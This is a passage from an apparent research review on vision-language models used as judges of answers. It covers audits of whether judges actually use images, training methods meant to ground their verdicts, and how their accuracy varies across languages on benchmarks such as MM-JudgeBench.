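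A model may register such a change and still not use it. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten models pictures such as a blue banana. The models' hidden states distinguished the altered picture from a normal one about as strongly when a model favoured "yellow" as when it favoured "blue". In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied errors about the colour, material and shape of objects. They estimate that the hidden states contained the correct information for 84% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Their method allows for mistakes in detecting that information, and its lower bounds are 78% and 61%.

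Text already in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let a model reason about one image, then swapped in a similar image with a different answer. The model then continued from a sentence about checking the picture again. The largest Qwen3-VL reasoning model answered 88.8% of questions correctly when it started with the second image, but 34.1% after the swap. When the user asked it to look again, accuracy rose to 85.4%.

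These studies test models that answer questions, but a judge might make the same mistake because it also has someone else's reasoning in its prompt. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that read a picture correctly when asked directly but follow the answer's account of it when judging. GroundJudge cannot separate an edit the model never registered from one it registered but did not use, because the definition of "reading" covers both. Khanbayov and Kurban have not yet tested whether an instruction to look again would help.

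An unchanged output doesn't always mean an error, either. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of the image that each question was about. On three benchmarks, the outputs of six models barely changed for 40% to 97% of samples, which Zhang interprets as ignoring the visual evidence. But blurring does not change the correct answer, and a model may infer it from the rest of the image. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered nearly 90% of the fifth of samples least affected by the blurring. When Zhang blurred the whole image instead, the same model's output barely changed in only 6% of samples.

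### The audit of nine judges

Khanbayov and Kurban used 104 examples from HallusionBench, 100 from ChartQA, 22 from ScienceQA and 16 from MathVista. Human reviewers checked 50 edits from each of the two larger samples and found them all valid. The table averages the four datasets with equal weight.

| Judge | VGS | GEDR | Calculated drop in reading accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
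| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |

InternVL3, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL spot false claims about unedited images almost equally often, but their VGS ranges from 0.21 to 0.49. An auditor who looked only at VGS would greatly overestimate how much the models differ on unedited images.

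Equal weighting gives the small datasets a lot of influence. GPT-4o's VGS is 0.95 on the 22 ScienceQA examples but 0.27 on ChartQA and 0.38 on HallusionBench.

GEDR was higher than VGS for every judge on both larger datasets. On those datasets, the median drop in reading accuracy was 0.31, and the typical judge acted on only 54% of the edits it should have been able to read. These figures include HallusionBench, where the identity may not hold. On ChartQA alone, the paper's results give a median drop of 0.15 and a share of 60%. ChartQA is the better guide to how much editing lowers accuracy, but it covers only one kind of image.

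Khanbayov and Kurban noticed the pattern before they derived the identity, so the audit was not originally a test of the theory. They later wrote down a prediction for a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, before running it. Its GEDR was higher than its VGS on all four datasets, including ChartQA, where its GEDR was 0.21 and its VGS was 0.04.

The researchers also tested whether judges miss edits because the changes are hard to see, which would mean that judges notice larger changes more often. In 511 edited charts, the researchers changed the height of bars by different amounts. Of the four open-weight judges tested, three did not respond more often to larger changes, and the fourth improved by less than 0.03. The cause of the missed edits therefore remains unclear.

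### Six false alarms, two of them convincing

Suppose an auditor rejects any judge with a VGS below 0.20. Khanbayov and Kurban count the rejection as a false alarm if the judge's GEDR on the same dataset is above 0.50, since a judge without the image should not exceed that. Six of the 36 judge-dataset pairs meet both conditions.

| Judge | Dataset | Examples | VGS | GEDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | ScienceQA | 22 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
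| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HallusionBench | 104 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| InternVL3 8B | HallusionBench | 104 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | HallusionBench | 104 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| InternVL3 8B | MathVista | 16 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | ChartQA | 100 | −0.05 | 0.51 |

The last four rows are weak evidence. A judge could easily get 51 of 100 charts or 9 of 16 maths figures right by guessing. The researchers also ran the five open-weight judges without images, and the highest detection rate was 0.60 on HallusionBench and 0.64 on ScienceQA. Only the first two rows exceed those rates, and nobody measured Claude's detection rate without images.

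Llama's result on ScienceQA does not fit the explanation that the judge missed the edits. Each question shows a map of the United States with one state highlighted and asks for that state's capital. Llama scored the correct reasoning above the false reasoning in all 22 cases, but its verdict never changed when the map was edited, blank, or taken from another question.

This happens because GroundJudge turns scores into pass or fail verdicts. Llama's average score moved from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edit, but individual scores rarely crossed the pass mark. Under the identity, Llama would count as having misread every edited map, even though it reacted to the edits. Comparing raw scores would avoid this problem.

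The researchers also checked directly by asking Llama to report what the maps showed. Its accuracy was 0.86 below its GEDR, which implies that it read only about 14% of the originals correctly. The paper attributes this gap to the pass mark too, but neither figure depends on the pass mark. The image probably influenced Llama's scores, since a text-only judge would be very unlikely to get all 22 right, but GEDR evidently did not measure reading accuracy in this case.

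ScienceQA also shows how easily text can give away the answer. In an early version, judges that weren't shown the map detected nearly every error, because the false capital was usually not one of the multiple-choice options. Fixing this reduced the dataset from 48 examples to 22.

### Why a blank image measures something else

The four proprietary judges in the audit changed more verdicts for blank images than for wrong ones, a sign that they partly react to the absence of a picture. The clearest case is Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ChartQA. It changed 95% of its verdicts for blank charts and 35% for wrong ones, but its VGS was only 0.04.

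A model can seem to depend on an image only because blanking the image makes more of its replies unreadable. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tested models that choose driving actions from images. One model's output changed when the frame was blank, but the whole change came from unreadable replies, which made up 54 of 144 for blank frames and 1 of 144 for real ones. The decisions in the readable replies showed no difference.

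A model's result without an image also partly reflects how it handles the missing image, which can depend on what the tester tells it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images without supplying them. The models confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases on average. They also answered benchmark questions less accurately when told to guess without an image than when the image was missing and they were not told.

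Tests with blank images are not always misleading. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on spatial questions. With a grey image, accuracy fell from 82% to 49% on horizontal positions but barely changed on vertical ones (59% and 60%). Black, noisy, scrambled and mismatched images all led to the same conclusion. When several kinds of wrong image give matching results, the model is unlikely to be reacting only to the absence of a picture.

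### Do the scores predict which answer a judge selects?

Khanbayov and Kurban also tested best-of-n selection on unedited images with eight of the nine judges, using the correct reasoning and several false versions for each example. On ChartQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked a false version 11% of the time and Llama 3.2 Vision 71% (8% and 55% in the paper's appendix). VisualPRM picked one 42% of the time, although it had the highest average VGS and GEDR of the eight. These rates include false versions that contain a logical error instead of a visual one.

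Across the eight judges, VGS had no correlation with the rate of false picks on ChartQA and a correlation of −0.42 on ScienceQA. For GEDR, the correlations were +0.60 and −0.66, so judges with better detection tended to make more false picks on ChartQA and fewer on ScienceQA. With only eight judges, both correlations could be due to chance.

On ChartQA, Claude had the lowest GEDR, at 0.21, but also the fewest false picks. The measures can disagree because a judge that gives the correct and false versions the same score gets no credit in GEDR, yet may still select the correct one when something else breaks the tie. A low GEDR, like a low VGS, therefore does not prove that a judge ignores the image. The audit also used only artificial errors, with one false claim inserted into otherwise correct reasoning, whereas a chatbot's real answers may contain several mistakes or none. Developers who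 plan to use a judge to select answers should test it on that task, with answers from the chatbot it will assess.

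## Can judges be trained to check answers against the image?

Judges can be trained to check answers against the image, at least in part. In the clearest test, a judge trained on answers with deliberately altered visual details failed to prefer the correct answer in 14.3% of pairs, down from 23.5% before that training. However, some of this improvement may come from the wording of the altered answers. Other methods, which make the judge describe the image first or let it zoom in, also raise accuracy, but few of the experiments directly test whether the judge relies on the image.

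### Misreading the image or following the answer

A judge may accept a false claim about an image because it misread the image, or because it followed the answer despite reading the image correctly. Park, Choi and colleagues measured both kinds of error in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*.

One example is a picture of a table of Nobel Prize winners, with eight for Canada and one for Italy in the 1990s. An answer gave the numbers as seven and three and concluded that Canada had four more. A human rater gave this answer 1 out of 5. A judge called Flex-Judge correctly read the numbers as eight and one and calculated a difference of seven, but then called the answer accurate and gave it 5.

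To count such errors, the team had judges compare a correct answer with a copy containing a visual error, and also asked each judge about the image directly. When a judge preferred the false answer, they counted the error as a misreading if the judge also failed the direct question, and as following the answer if it got the question right.

| Judge | Correct | Misread the image | Followed the answer |
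|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge 7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex 7B | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

All three judges are built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and each followed the answer more often than it misread the image. Better vision alone would therefore leave more than half of the errors uncorrected. Cai and colleagues' results with plausible explanations are separate evidence that judges follow the text.

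### What a judge can learn from text alone

*Flex-Judge* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used no images to train its judge. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 1,000 evaluations of text answers, each with written reasoning followed by scores. A text-only judge, JudgeLRM-7B, wrote the evaluations. The team kept those whose scores matched GPT-4o's and favoured those with long reasoning.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Flex-Judge 7B | LLaVA-Critic 7B |
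|---|---|---|---|
| MLLM-as-a-Judge, correlation with human scores | 0.165 | 0.332 | 0.314 |
| MLLM-as-a-Judge, pairwise accuracy without ties | 42.5% | 65.5% | 68.9% |
| VL-RewardBench, overall accuracy | 36.3% | 48.6% | 43.7% |

LLaVA-Critic was trained on 113,000 examples with images, yet Flex-Judge beat it on two of the three measures, so some judging skill evidently transfers from text. Much of that skill seems to come from reasoning before giving a verdict. When Ko and colleagues trained a version of Flex-Judge to give its verdict before its reasons, it scored only 39.3% on VL-RewardBench.

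Training on more text improved the judge's accuracy on text but reduced it on images, which Ko and colleagues attribute to the model losing some of its ability to process visual input. A version trained on 1,000 examples with images scored 43.8% on VL-RewardBench, about five points below Flex-Judge. The team concludes that the quality of the examples matters more than whether they include images. However, Flex-Judge wrote the reasoning for the image examples, without the check against GPT-4o's scores, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of good image data.

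Flex-Judge was trained only on text, so its training could not reward it for using an image. Its misreading errors still fell from 14.0% to 9.4%, a larger drop than in its errors of following the answer. Text training is unlikely to have improved the model's vision. Reasoning before judging may have helped it use the vision it already had. Alternatively, it may have picked more correct answers from their wording when it could not read the image, so the lower misreading rate does not prove that it read images better.

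### Answers with one altered visual detail

Park and colleagues wanted training data in which the wording gives little help. They built sets of three answers to the same question about an image:

1. They took a preferred answer from MMPR, an existing collection of image preferences, and kept it only if it matched the known correct answer.
2. A strong model such as GPT-5 listed three to six visible details that matter to the question but do not appear in it, such as a colour or a number of objects.
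3. The model rewrote the answer with one or a few of these details changed, keeping its format and logic.
4. It wrote another version with both a visual error and faulty reasoning.
5. The team discarded rewritten answers that still reached the right conclusion.

Suppose a photograph shows five apples and two pears, and the question is how many more apples there are. The correct answer is "Five apples and two pears, so three more." The version with a visual error is "Six apples and two pears, so four more." The version with both errors is "Six apples and two pears, so eight more."

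You can reject the last answer without the photograph because the subtraction is wrong. Judges without this training were more than 80% accurate on answers like this, but their accuracy dropped by more than 10 points when only the visual detail was wrong.

The finished dataset has about 3,000 such sets. General questions about images make up 45%, and the rest cover science, maths, text in images, charts and image quality.

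### The ranking reward

The judge scores all three answers, and its reward depends on the order of the scores:

reward = 1 − d / 3.

Here d is the number of swaps between neighbouring answers needed to reach the right order. The paper calls d an edit distance, but the rewards it lists match this count of swaps. Output in the wrong format receives a reward of zero.

| Judge's order, best first | Swaps | Reward |
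|---|---|---|
| Correct, visual error, both errors | 0 | 1 |
| Visual error, correct, both errors | 1 | 2/3 |
| Visual error, both errors, correct | 2 | 1/3 |
| Both errors, visual error, correct | 3 | 0 |

A judge that ignored the photograph could still earn a high reward. If it put the answer with the bad subtraction last and guessed the order of the other two, it would average 0.83, leaving only 0.17 that requires the image. Ordering all three at random would average 0.5.

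GRPO makes that small difference matter because it compares attempts with one another. Suppose all five attempts put the illogical answer last, but only three order the other two correctly. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 2/3 and 2/3, and the advantages are about +0.8 for the three correct attempts and −1.2 for the others. Since all five attempts place the illogical answer correctly, the model can learn only from how they judged the apples.

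### Did Perception-Judge become better grounded?

Park and colleagues trained two main versions of their judge, one starting from Flex-Judge and one from Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. The table shows their results on MLLM-as-a-Judge. The last column shows how far the judge's ranking of several answers is from the human ranking, so lower is better.

| Judge | Correlation with human scores | Pairwise accuracy without ties | Ranking distance |
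|---|---|---|---|
| Flex-Judge 7B | 0.303 | 62.3% | 0.517 |
| Perception-Judge-Flex 7B | 0.350 | 64.5% | 0.505 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 0.356 | 66.3% | 0.498 |
| Perception-Judge-Qwen3 4B | 0.381 | 69.1% | 0.444 |

The correlations are plain averages of the benchmark's 14 tasks. By that measure, GPT-4o, at 0.439, is well ahead of Perception-Judge-Flex. The paper lists higher correlations, including 0.466 for Perception-Judge-Flex, but that figure is not a plain average, so it can't be compared with GPT-4o's.

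Park and colleagues got the numbers in the Flex-Judge row by rerunning the model themselves. Ko and colleagues had reported 65.5% pairwise accuracy and a ranking distance of 0.426 for Flex-Judge, both better than Perception-Judge-Flex's results. The improvement over Qwen3-VL is therefore more convincing than the improvement over Flex-Judge.

These gains are weak evidence of better grounding, because ordinary preference data produced most of the improvement in pairwise accuracy. In a separate comparison with 10,000 training examples each, ordinary MMPR pairs raised Flex-Judge's accuracy from 62.3% to 64.1%. Pairs with altered details raised it to 64.4%, and adding the ranking reward brought it to 64.8%.

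The error rates are better evidence. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, GEDR measures something close to choosing between a true and a false account of the same unedited image, and there Perception-Judge-Flex gained nine points over Flex-Judge. The training was meant to reduce errors of following the answer, and these fell by almost half.

In Perception-Judge's training data, the correct answers are originals and a language model rewrote the false ones, much as in POVID, where reward models could identify the rewritten answers without the images. If the test answers carry similar traces, Perception-Judge may have learned to recognise rewritten text. Park and colleagues report no results with the images removed, or from a text-only counterpart like the one used in shortcut-aware training. They acknowledge that the judge still fails on very fine details and complex spatial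 relationships.

### MJ1: describe first, score last

Kumar and colleagues start from a different diagnosis. A vision-language model pays less attention to the image as its output grows longer, and a judge usually gives its scores at the very end. Their judge MJ1, from March 2026, therefore works in five steps:

1. It describes what the images show.
2. It lists the claims that each answer makes.
3. It checks each claim against its own description.
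4. It compares the answers on a set of criteria.
5. It gives each answer a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

In the apple example, the judge would write "five apples" before checking the claim that there are six. Like BIRCH, this procedure also works as a prompt for an untrained model. The table shows the effects of the prompt and of training separately for two tasks from Multimodal RewardBench 2.

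| Version of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Image editing | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, free reasoning | 62.4% | 53.4% |
| Untrained, five-step prompt | 66.2% | 55.1% |
| MJ1, after training | 78.1% | 76.4% |

The first two rows use 500 pairs per task and the last uses all 1,000, so the differences are approximate. Still, training clearly helped far more than the prompt did. The prompt's gain on visual reasoning is eight or nine pairs and could be due to chance.

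MJ1 first learned to imitate written examples of the five steps and then trained with GRPO, using 70,000 preference examples from three datasets other than Multimodal RewardBench 2. More than half of the preference examples concern edited images. Kumar and colleagues did not train a version on the same data without the five steps, so much of the 12-to-21-point gain may come from practice at judging rather than from the steps.

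The GRPO reward gives up to 0.2 points for format, 1 for choosing the right answer and 1 for consistency. To test consistency, the team swaps answers A and B, along with their descriptions, claims and checks, and has the judge redo only the last two steps. If the judge first scored A at 8 and B at 5, it earns the point by now scoring A at 5 and B at 8, because its preference has followed the content. If A still wins, the judge was favouring A's position. Before the team added this reward, the model chose A about twice as often as B. Afterwards, it chose them nearly equally often.

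This removes a bias but does not test whether the judge used the image. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would pass, because the swap doesn't change which answer is longer. Kumar and colleagues concede that a model could produce "consistency theater", meaning coherent descriptions that have nothing to do with the image, though they consider this difficult.

The MJ1 paper tested blank images and images from other questions, but only on the untrained model with the five-step prompt. Accuracy fell close to chance with both, and consistency was lowest with the mismatched images. However, in the image-editing task the images are the answers, so no judge could do well without them. The trained MJ1 judges more accurately than its base model, but it is unknown whether its judgments are better grounded in the images.

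### Judges that zoom in or mark the error

A judge can also fetch visual evidence while it reasons. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained ARM-Thinker, a judge based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to use tools that enlarge part of an image, find pages in a long document, or check rules such as a word limit. In one example, two answers give different postcodes for an address in a document. The original Qwen model accepted the wrong one after quoting an address in Las Vegas. ARM-Thinker retrieved the relevant page and found the right postcode, in Carson City.

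Training had two stages. The first rewarded the judge for any attempt to use a tool. The second rewarded correct verdicts, with an extra reward if a tool call had also succeeded. The team tested the trained judge with and without tools on its own benchmark of 1,499 questions.

| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.1% | 44.3% |
| ARM-Thinker 7B | 59.2% | 64.6% |

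Training without tools accounts for 13 of the 18.5 points gained. The other 5.4 come from giving the same trained model tools on the same questions, so they isolate the effect of access to evidence. Not all of that evidence is visual, because part of the benchmark tests rules about text. On V*, a test of small details in large images, zooming raised ARM-Thinker's accuracy from 82.2% to 86.4%, but there it was answering questions, not judging answers. Tools lowered the untrained model's accuracy on V* from 75.4% to 50.3%, so a zoom function doesn't help a judge that hasn't learned when to use it.

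Several methods from 2026 apply similar ideas to generated images and video. *VR-Thinker* lets a reward model retrieve visual evidence during its reasoning, so it does not have to take in everything at the start. *Getting Space Right* introduces a critic that uses tools to check where objects are in a generated image. The critic chose the better image in 95.1% of cases, compared with 84.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

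The verifier in *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) draws boxes around the errors it finds as well as giving a verdict, because a verdict alone can be correct by chance. A simple rule can score a box, whereas checking a written explanation usually takes another model. Scoring boxes is a promising way to reward grounding, because a judge that ignores the image is unlikely to locate the error. It works better for visible mistakes than for missing objects, which have no obvious location.

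High accuracy on hallucination pairs is weaker evidence that a judge checks answers against the image. *Rationale Matters* (2026) trains a judge to write its own criteria, with guidance from a second model. The judge scored 93.1% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, against 85.7% for R1-Reward, and the paper suggests that the judge's criteria are especially sensitive to factual grounding. But, as with the scalar model trained only on RLAIF-V, this accuracy may not carry over to other errors.

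### Which of these judges can others use?

Code is easier to find than trained models. Park and colleagues link to their training and evaluation code, and their paper includes the prompts for building the dataset. But in May 2026, Perception-Judge's project page had neither weights nor data. Rebuilding the dataset would require a strong model to rewrite the answers.

Kumar and colleagues link to a demo of MJ1 but not to its weights. They print the five-step prompt in full, so developers can use it with any vision-language model. The Flex-Judge and ARM-Thinker papers link to public code repositories.

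## How do vision-language judges perform in languages other than English?

The best vision-language judges are nearly as accurate in other languages as in English, but open-weight models lose more accuracy, especially in low-resource languages. In the largest test, seven proprietary models lost no accuracy on average outside English, while 15 open-weight models lost about 2 points. Accuracy differed far more between models, by up to 46 points. However, the test translated the questions and answers but left the images unchanged, so a question in Kazakh could come with a chart labelled in English. No published study appears to have tested whether trained reward models rely on the image as much in other languages as in English.

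### How MM-JudgeBench works

In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar and colleagues built MM-JudgeBench from two English datasets, VL-RewardBench (1,250 difficult pairs) and OpenCQA (open-ended questions about charts). Both are available in 25 languages, for a total of over 60,000 pairs. The languages are those of the text benchmark M-RewardBench plus Bengali and Kazakh, and only Kazakh is low-resource.

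Gemini 3 Pro translated each question and its two answers into the other 24 languages. The team scored the translations automatically with LaBSE, which compares the meaning of two texts, and CometKiwi, which estimates translation quality. If a translation scored below 0.75, a person checked it by translating it back into English, and the team redid or dropped the bad ones.

The judge sees the image, the question and both answers. It must return JSON that names the better answer and gives a brief reason. The team showed the judge every pair of answers in both orders and averaged the two accuracies.

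In one example, two answers describe a photograph of a dog tied to a bench. One is correct, and the other adds an inscription on the bench that does not exist. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the correct answer in English but the one with the invented inscription in French, because it was "more detailed". One reversal can't show that French caused the error, but the French choice resembles the preference for informative answers that Zou and colleagues found in English.

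A smaller benchmark, PolyVis, existed before MM-JudgeBench, which Laskar and colleagues call the first large benchmark of its kind. PolyVis tests judges in 12 languages on hallucinations, safety, knowledge and reasoning. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge under Multilingual, Multimodal and Multi-domain Constraints* (NeurIPS 2025) introduced PolyVis and found that accuracy depends on the combination of task, language and model.

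### Gaps between languages and between models

The table shows nine of the 22 models on the translated VL-RewardBench pairs.

| Judge | English | Average of the other 24 | Kazakh | English minus Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 81.3% | 80.6% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6% | 76.6% | 75.7% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 71.2% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.6% | 68.8% | 62.0% | 7.6 |
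| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.9% | 62.2% | 58.5% | 4.4 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 62.0% | 58.7% | 53.3% | 8.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.6% | 56.5% | 51.9% | 2.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.2% | 44.8% | 40.1% | 10.1 |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | 50.1% | 49.5% | 52.5% | −2.4 |

Accuracy depends much more on the model than on the language. GPT-5 is 12 points ahead of Qwen3-VL-32B in English and 19 points ahead in Kazakh. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open-weight model in the test, is about as accurate in Kazakh as the 8-billion-parameter version is in English.

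Except in Kazakh, the losses are mostly small. Qwen3-VL-32B scores between 66% and 71% in every other language, and it does slightly better in Italian, German and Russian than in English. Differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

*Lost in Translation* states that most models did best in English, but its table shows this for only five of the 22. Kazakh was the worst language, or tied for worst, for 11 of the 22. English had a clearer advantage on the chart questions, where 13 of 15 open-weight models scored highest in it.

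Accuracy dropped more in Kazakh on a third set of pairs, a translation of Multimodal RewardBench. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 63.2% in English to 52.1% in Kazakh, barely above guessing, and InternVL3.5-8B fell from 64.3% to 49.5%. GPT-5 Mini lost less than one percentage point. A small open judge that works acceptably in Kazakh on one benchmark may therefore fail on another.

No type of task was consistently harder outside English. InternVL3.5 lost the most on hallucination pairs (3.0 points) and Qwen3-VL on maths (2.0). The GPT models lost 3.5 points on general questions, or only about six pairs, but gained slightly on the other two types.

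The paper's text also gives accuracy by task "across all models" as 73.4% for hallucinations, 68.5% for maths and 49.7% for general questions. These numbers are identical to those for Qwen3-VL-32B alone. They can't be averages for all 22 models, whose overall accuracy averages 58%.

The paper does not report how often a judge changes its verdict on the same pair from one language to another.

### Why did LLaVA-Critic score about 50%?

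LLaVA-Critic, the only model tested that was built specifically for judging, scored from 44.1% in Spanish to 52.5% in Kazakh. Laskar and colleagues take this as a sign that it generalises poorly, but its English score is just as low, so language cannot be the main problem.

The required JSON output format is one possible cause. LLaVA-Critic was trained to give verdicts in response to different instructions, which did not ask for JSON, and only 69.3% of its outputs followed the format. Nearly all the other open models with more than 2 billion parameters followed it in over 95% of their outputs. The scoring program counted an output as wrong if it could not find a verdict in it.

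How much the formatting errors lowered LLaVA-Critic's score depends on how many of the badly formatted outputs the program could still read. If it could read none, LLaVA-Critic must have been right in 71% of the others (49.5 / 69.3), which would put it ahead of Qwen3-VL-32B. That is hard to believe, because two other teams measured only 41% and 44% for the same critic on the English original. More likely, the program recovered many of the verdicts. Even if it recovered none, replacing the missing verdicts with coin flips would raise the score by only 15 points, to about 65%.

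Position bias is another possible cause. The team measured it as the difference in accuracy between the original and reversed answer orders. For LLaVA-Critic, this difference averaged 15.8 points. Its variance across languages was 180, the highest of the 15 open models. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 13 points, compared with less than 2 for the model's accuracy.

LLaVA-Critic's score is steady across languages even though its behaviour is unstable, because the score averages results from both answer orders. Suppose a judge scores 50% in both orders in one language, but 70% in one order and 30% in the other in a second language. It averages 50% in both languages, although its verdicts in the second depend heavily on where the answers appear. A judge that always chose the first answer would also average exactly 50% in every language.

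Position bias does not always make a judge inaccurate. Qwen3-VL-4B had a larger bias (36.4 points) but averaged 61.9% accuracy. On the chart questions, LLaVA-Critic had a bias of only 2 points, but its accuracy was just 57%.

Format and position bias probably both contributed, but the published results don't distinguish their effects from poor judgement. A fairer test would use the critic's own instructions and report the share of readable verdicts in each language.

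The order of the answers also affects other judges more outside English. The average position bias rose from 11.0 to 14.4 points for Qwen3-VL, from 15.8 to 31.2 for InternVL3.5 and from 5.1 to 10.0 for Gemma 3. Developers who compare answers in other languages should therefore run each comparison in both orders, even if one order is good enough in English.

### The effect of translation quality

Laskar and colleagues repeated the test with translations from two cheaper models. Qwen3-VL-32B's average accuracy fell from 68.8% with Gemini 3 Pro's translations to 64.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 58.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. This drop of almost 11 points is larger than the model's gap between English and Kazakh, and much larger than the difference between translation systems on M-RewardBench.

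The Qwen3-VL models kept the same ranking with all three translators, but this does not establish the team's conclusion that the differences between languages are genuine. If Gemini 3 Pro translates into Kazakh less well than into Dutch, every model could lose accuracy in Kazakh while the ranking stays the same.

GPT-5's results are better evidence because it still scored 80.6% in Kazakh. It would have lost accuracy too if translation had often destroyed the difference between the two answers, so most of the Kazakh pairs must contain enough information for a strong judge to find the better answer. Awkward wording could still have hurt weaker judges.

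People checked only part of the translations. About 200 examples were translated back into English, and one annotator who compared them with the originals rated 0.5% as bad. This method can miss clumsy phrasing, because the second translation may smooth it out. A native Bengali speaker rated 300 examples directly and found none bad. The paper describes no such check for Kazakh, the language with the largest losses.

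### Training on translated image preferences

The team also released a training set of over 100,000 pairs, made by translating Multimodal RewardBench. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on it to output a verdict without reasons, then tested it on the translated VL-RewardBench pairs. Accuracy rose by 14 points compared with asking the untuned model for a verdict alone, and by 10 points compared with asking it for reasons as well. That implies an accuracy of about 72%, higher than the untuned Qwen3-VL-32B. (The paper writes the gains as percentages. If they are relative, the result is closer to 68%.)

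This is a large improvement for a fairly simple method, but it doesn't show that the translations were necessary, because the team did not train a version on the English pairs alone. In text-only experiments, English preference data often worked as well as translated data, and the same could be true here. The paper also doesn't report the fine-tuned model's results by language, so we don't know whether its performance in Kazakh caught up with its performance in English.

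In an earlier study, *Mitigating Multilingual Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Qu, Song and colleagues (2024) compared translated image preferences with newly generated ones, but used them to train a chatbot instead of a judge. They translated 1,735 English pairs, each with a correct answer and one containing a hallucination, into 12 languages. To get new pairs, they had LLaVA-1.5 write 20 answers to each question in each language, translated the answers into English, and compared them with the original pair. They labelled answers close to the correct one as chosen and those close to the hallucinated one as rejected. In a second version, they labelled the answers furthest from the correct one as rejected.

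The table shows average accuracy on yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, over English and the 12 other languages.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Example answers in several languages | 74.6% |
| Plus translated pairs | 77.1% |
| Plus new pairs, close to the hallucinated answer | 76.6% |
| Plus new pairs, far from the correct answer | 75.1% |
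| Plus all three kinds of pair | 79.4% |

Most of the gain came from the example answers, because the original model often failed to give a usable yes or no answer in languages other than English. Translated pairs did slightly better than either kind of new pair, and the combination did best. Qu and colleagues did not test the chatbot as an implicit reward model.

### Chart labels from GPT-5 and English text in images

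OpenCQA has no preference labels, so Laskar and colleagues treated GPT-5's verdicts as correct. The chart results therefore measure agreement with GPT-5. Three people checked 300 of the labels, and at least two agreed with GPT-5 in 93.5% of cases.

A judge can also decide some chart pairs without looking at the chart. In the paper's example, the question is what Americans think about space debris. One answer discusses debris at length, and the other gives a figure about confidence in basic research, so a judge can reject the second answer as off topic.

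The team translated the questions and answers but not the images. The chart about space debris, for example, keeps its English title in the French version. A judge that reads English well can therefore take the facts from the chart and needs the other language only for the question and answers. Someone in Kazakhstan is more likely to ask about a chart labelled in Kazakh or Russian, which could be harder for a judge.

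Tests of chatbots suggest that language matters. For *POLYCHARTQA*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) translated the data behind each chart and redrew it, so that the labels were in the same language as the question. The chatbots did much better in English than in other languages, especially low-resource languages with non-Latin scripts. Nobody seems to have used such charts to test judges.

### Do judges check the image in other languages?

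MM-JudgeBench includes no test with missing or altered images, so its scores can't show whether a judge uses the image. The closest available test of judges is in Korean. For *KOFFVQA*, Kim and Jung (2025) wrote 275 questions about images, with grading criteria such as 4 points for saying that the middle door is blue. They then had judges grade one answer to each question, with and without the image, and compared the grades with their own.

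| Judge | Correct grades without the image | Correct grades with the image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.0% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o and Gemini both judged slightly worse when they were given the image, but only by about eight answers for GPT-4o and three for Gemini. The criteria already contained the correct answers, and the instructions told the judges to use nothing else. In one case, GPT-4o still mistook a blue door for a green one and took points off a correct answer. So judges sometimes use the image when judging in Korean, even when told not to. Kim and Jung did not run the same test in English, and we can infer little from their results about judges that have no written criteria.

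A second test measures more directly whether models can match text to images, but it covers general-purpose models instead of trained judges. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) pairs each of 953 photographs with an edited copy in which one object has changed. For example, a man feeds an elephant in one image and a giraffe in the other. Each image has a caption in 14 languages, which native speakers corrected after machine translation. Each caption is right for one of the two images, so a model can't find the correct match from the wording alone.

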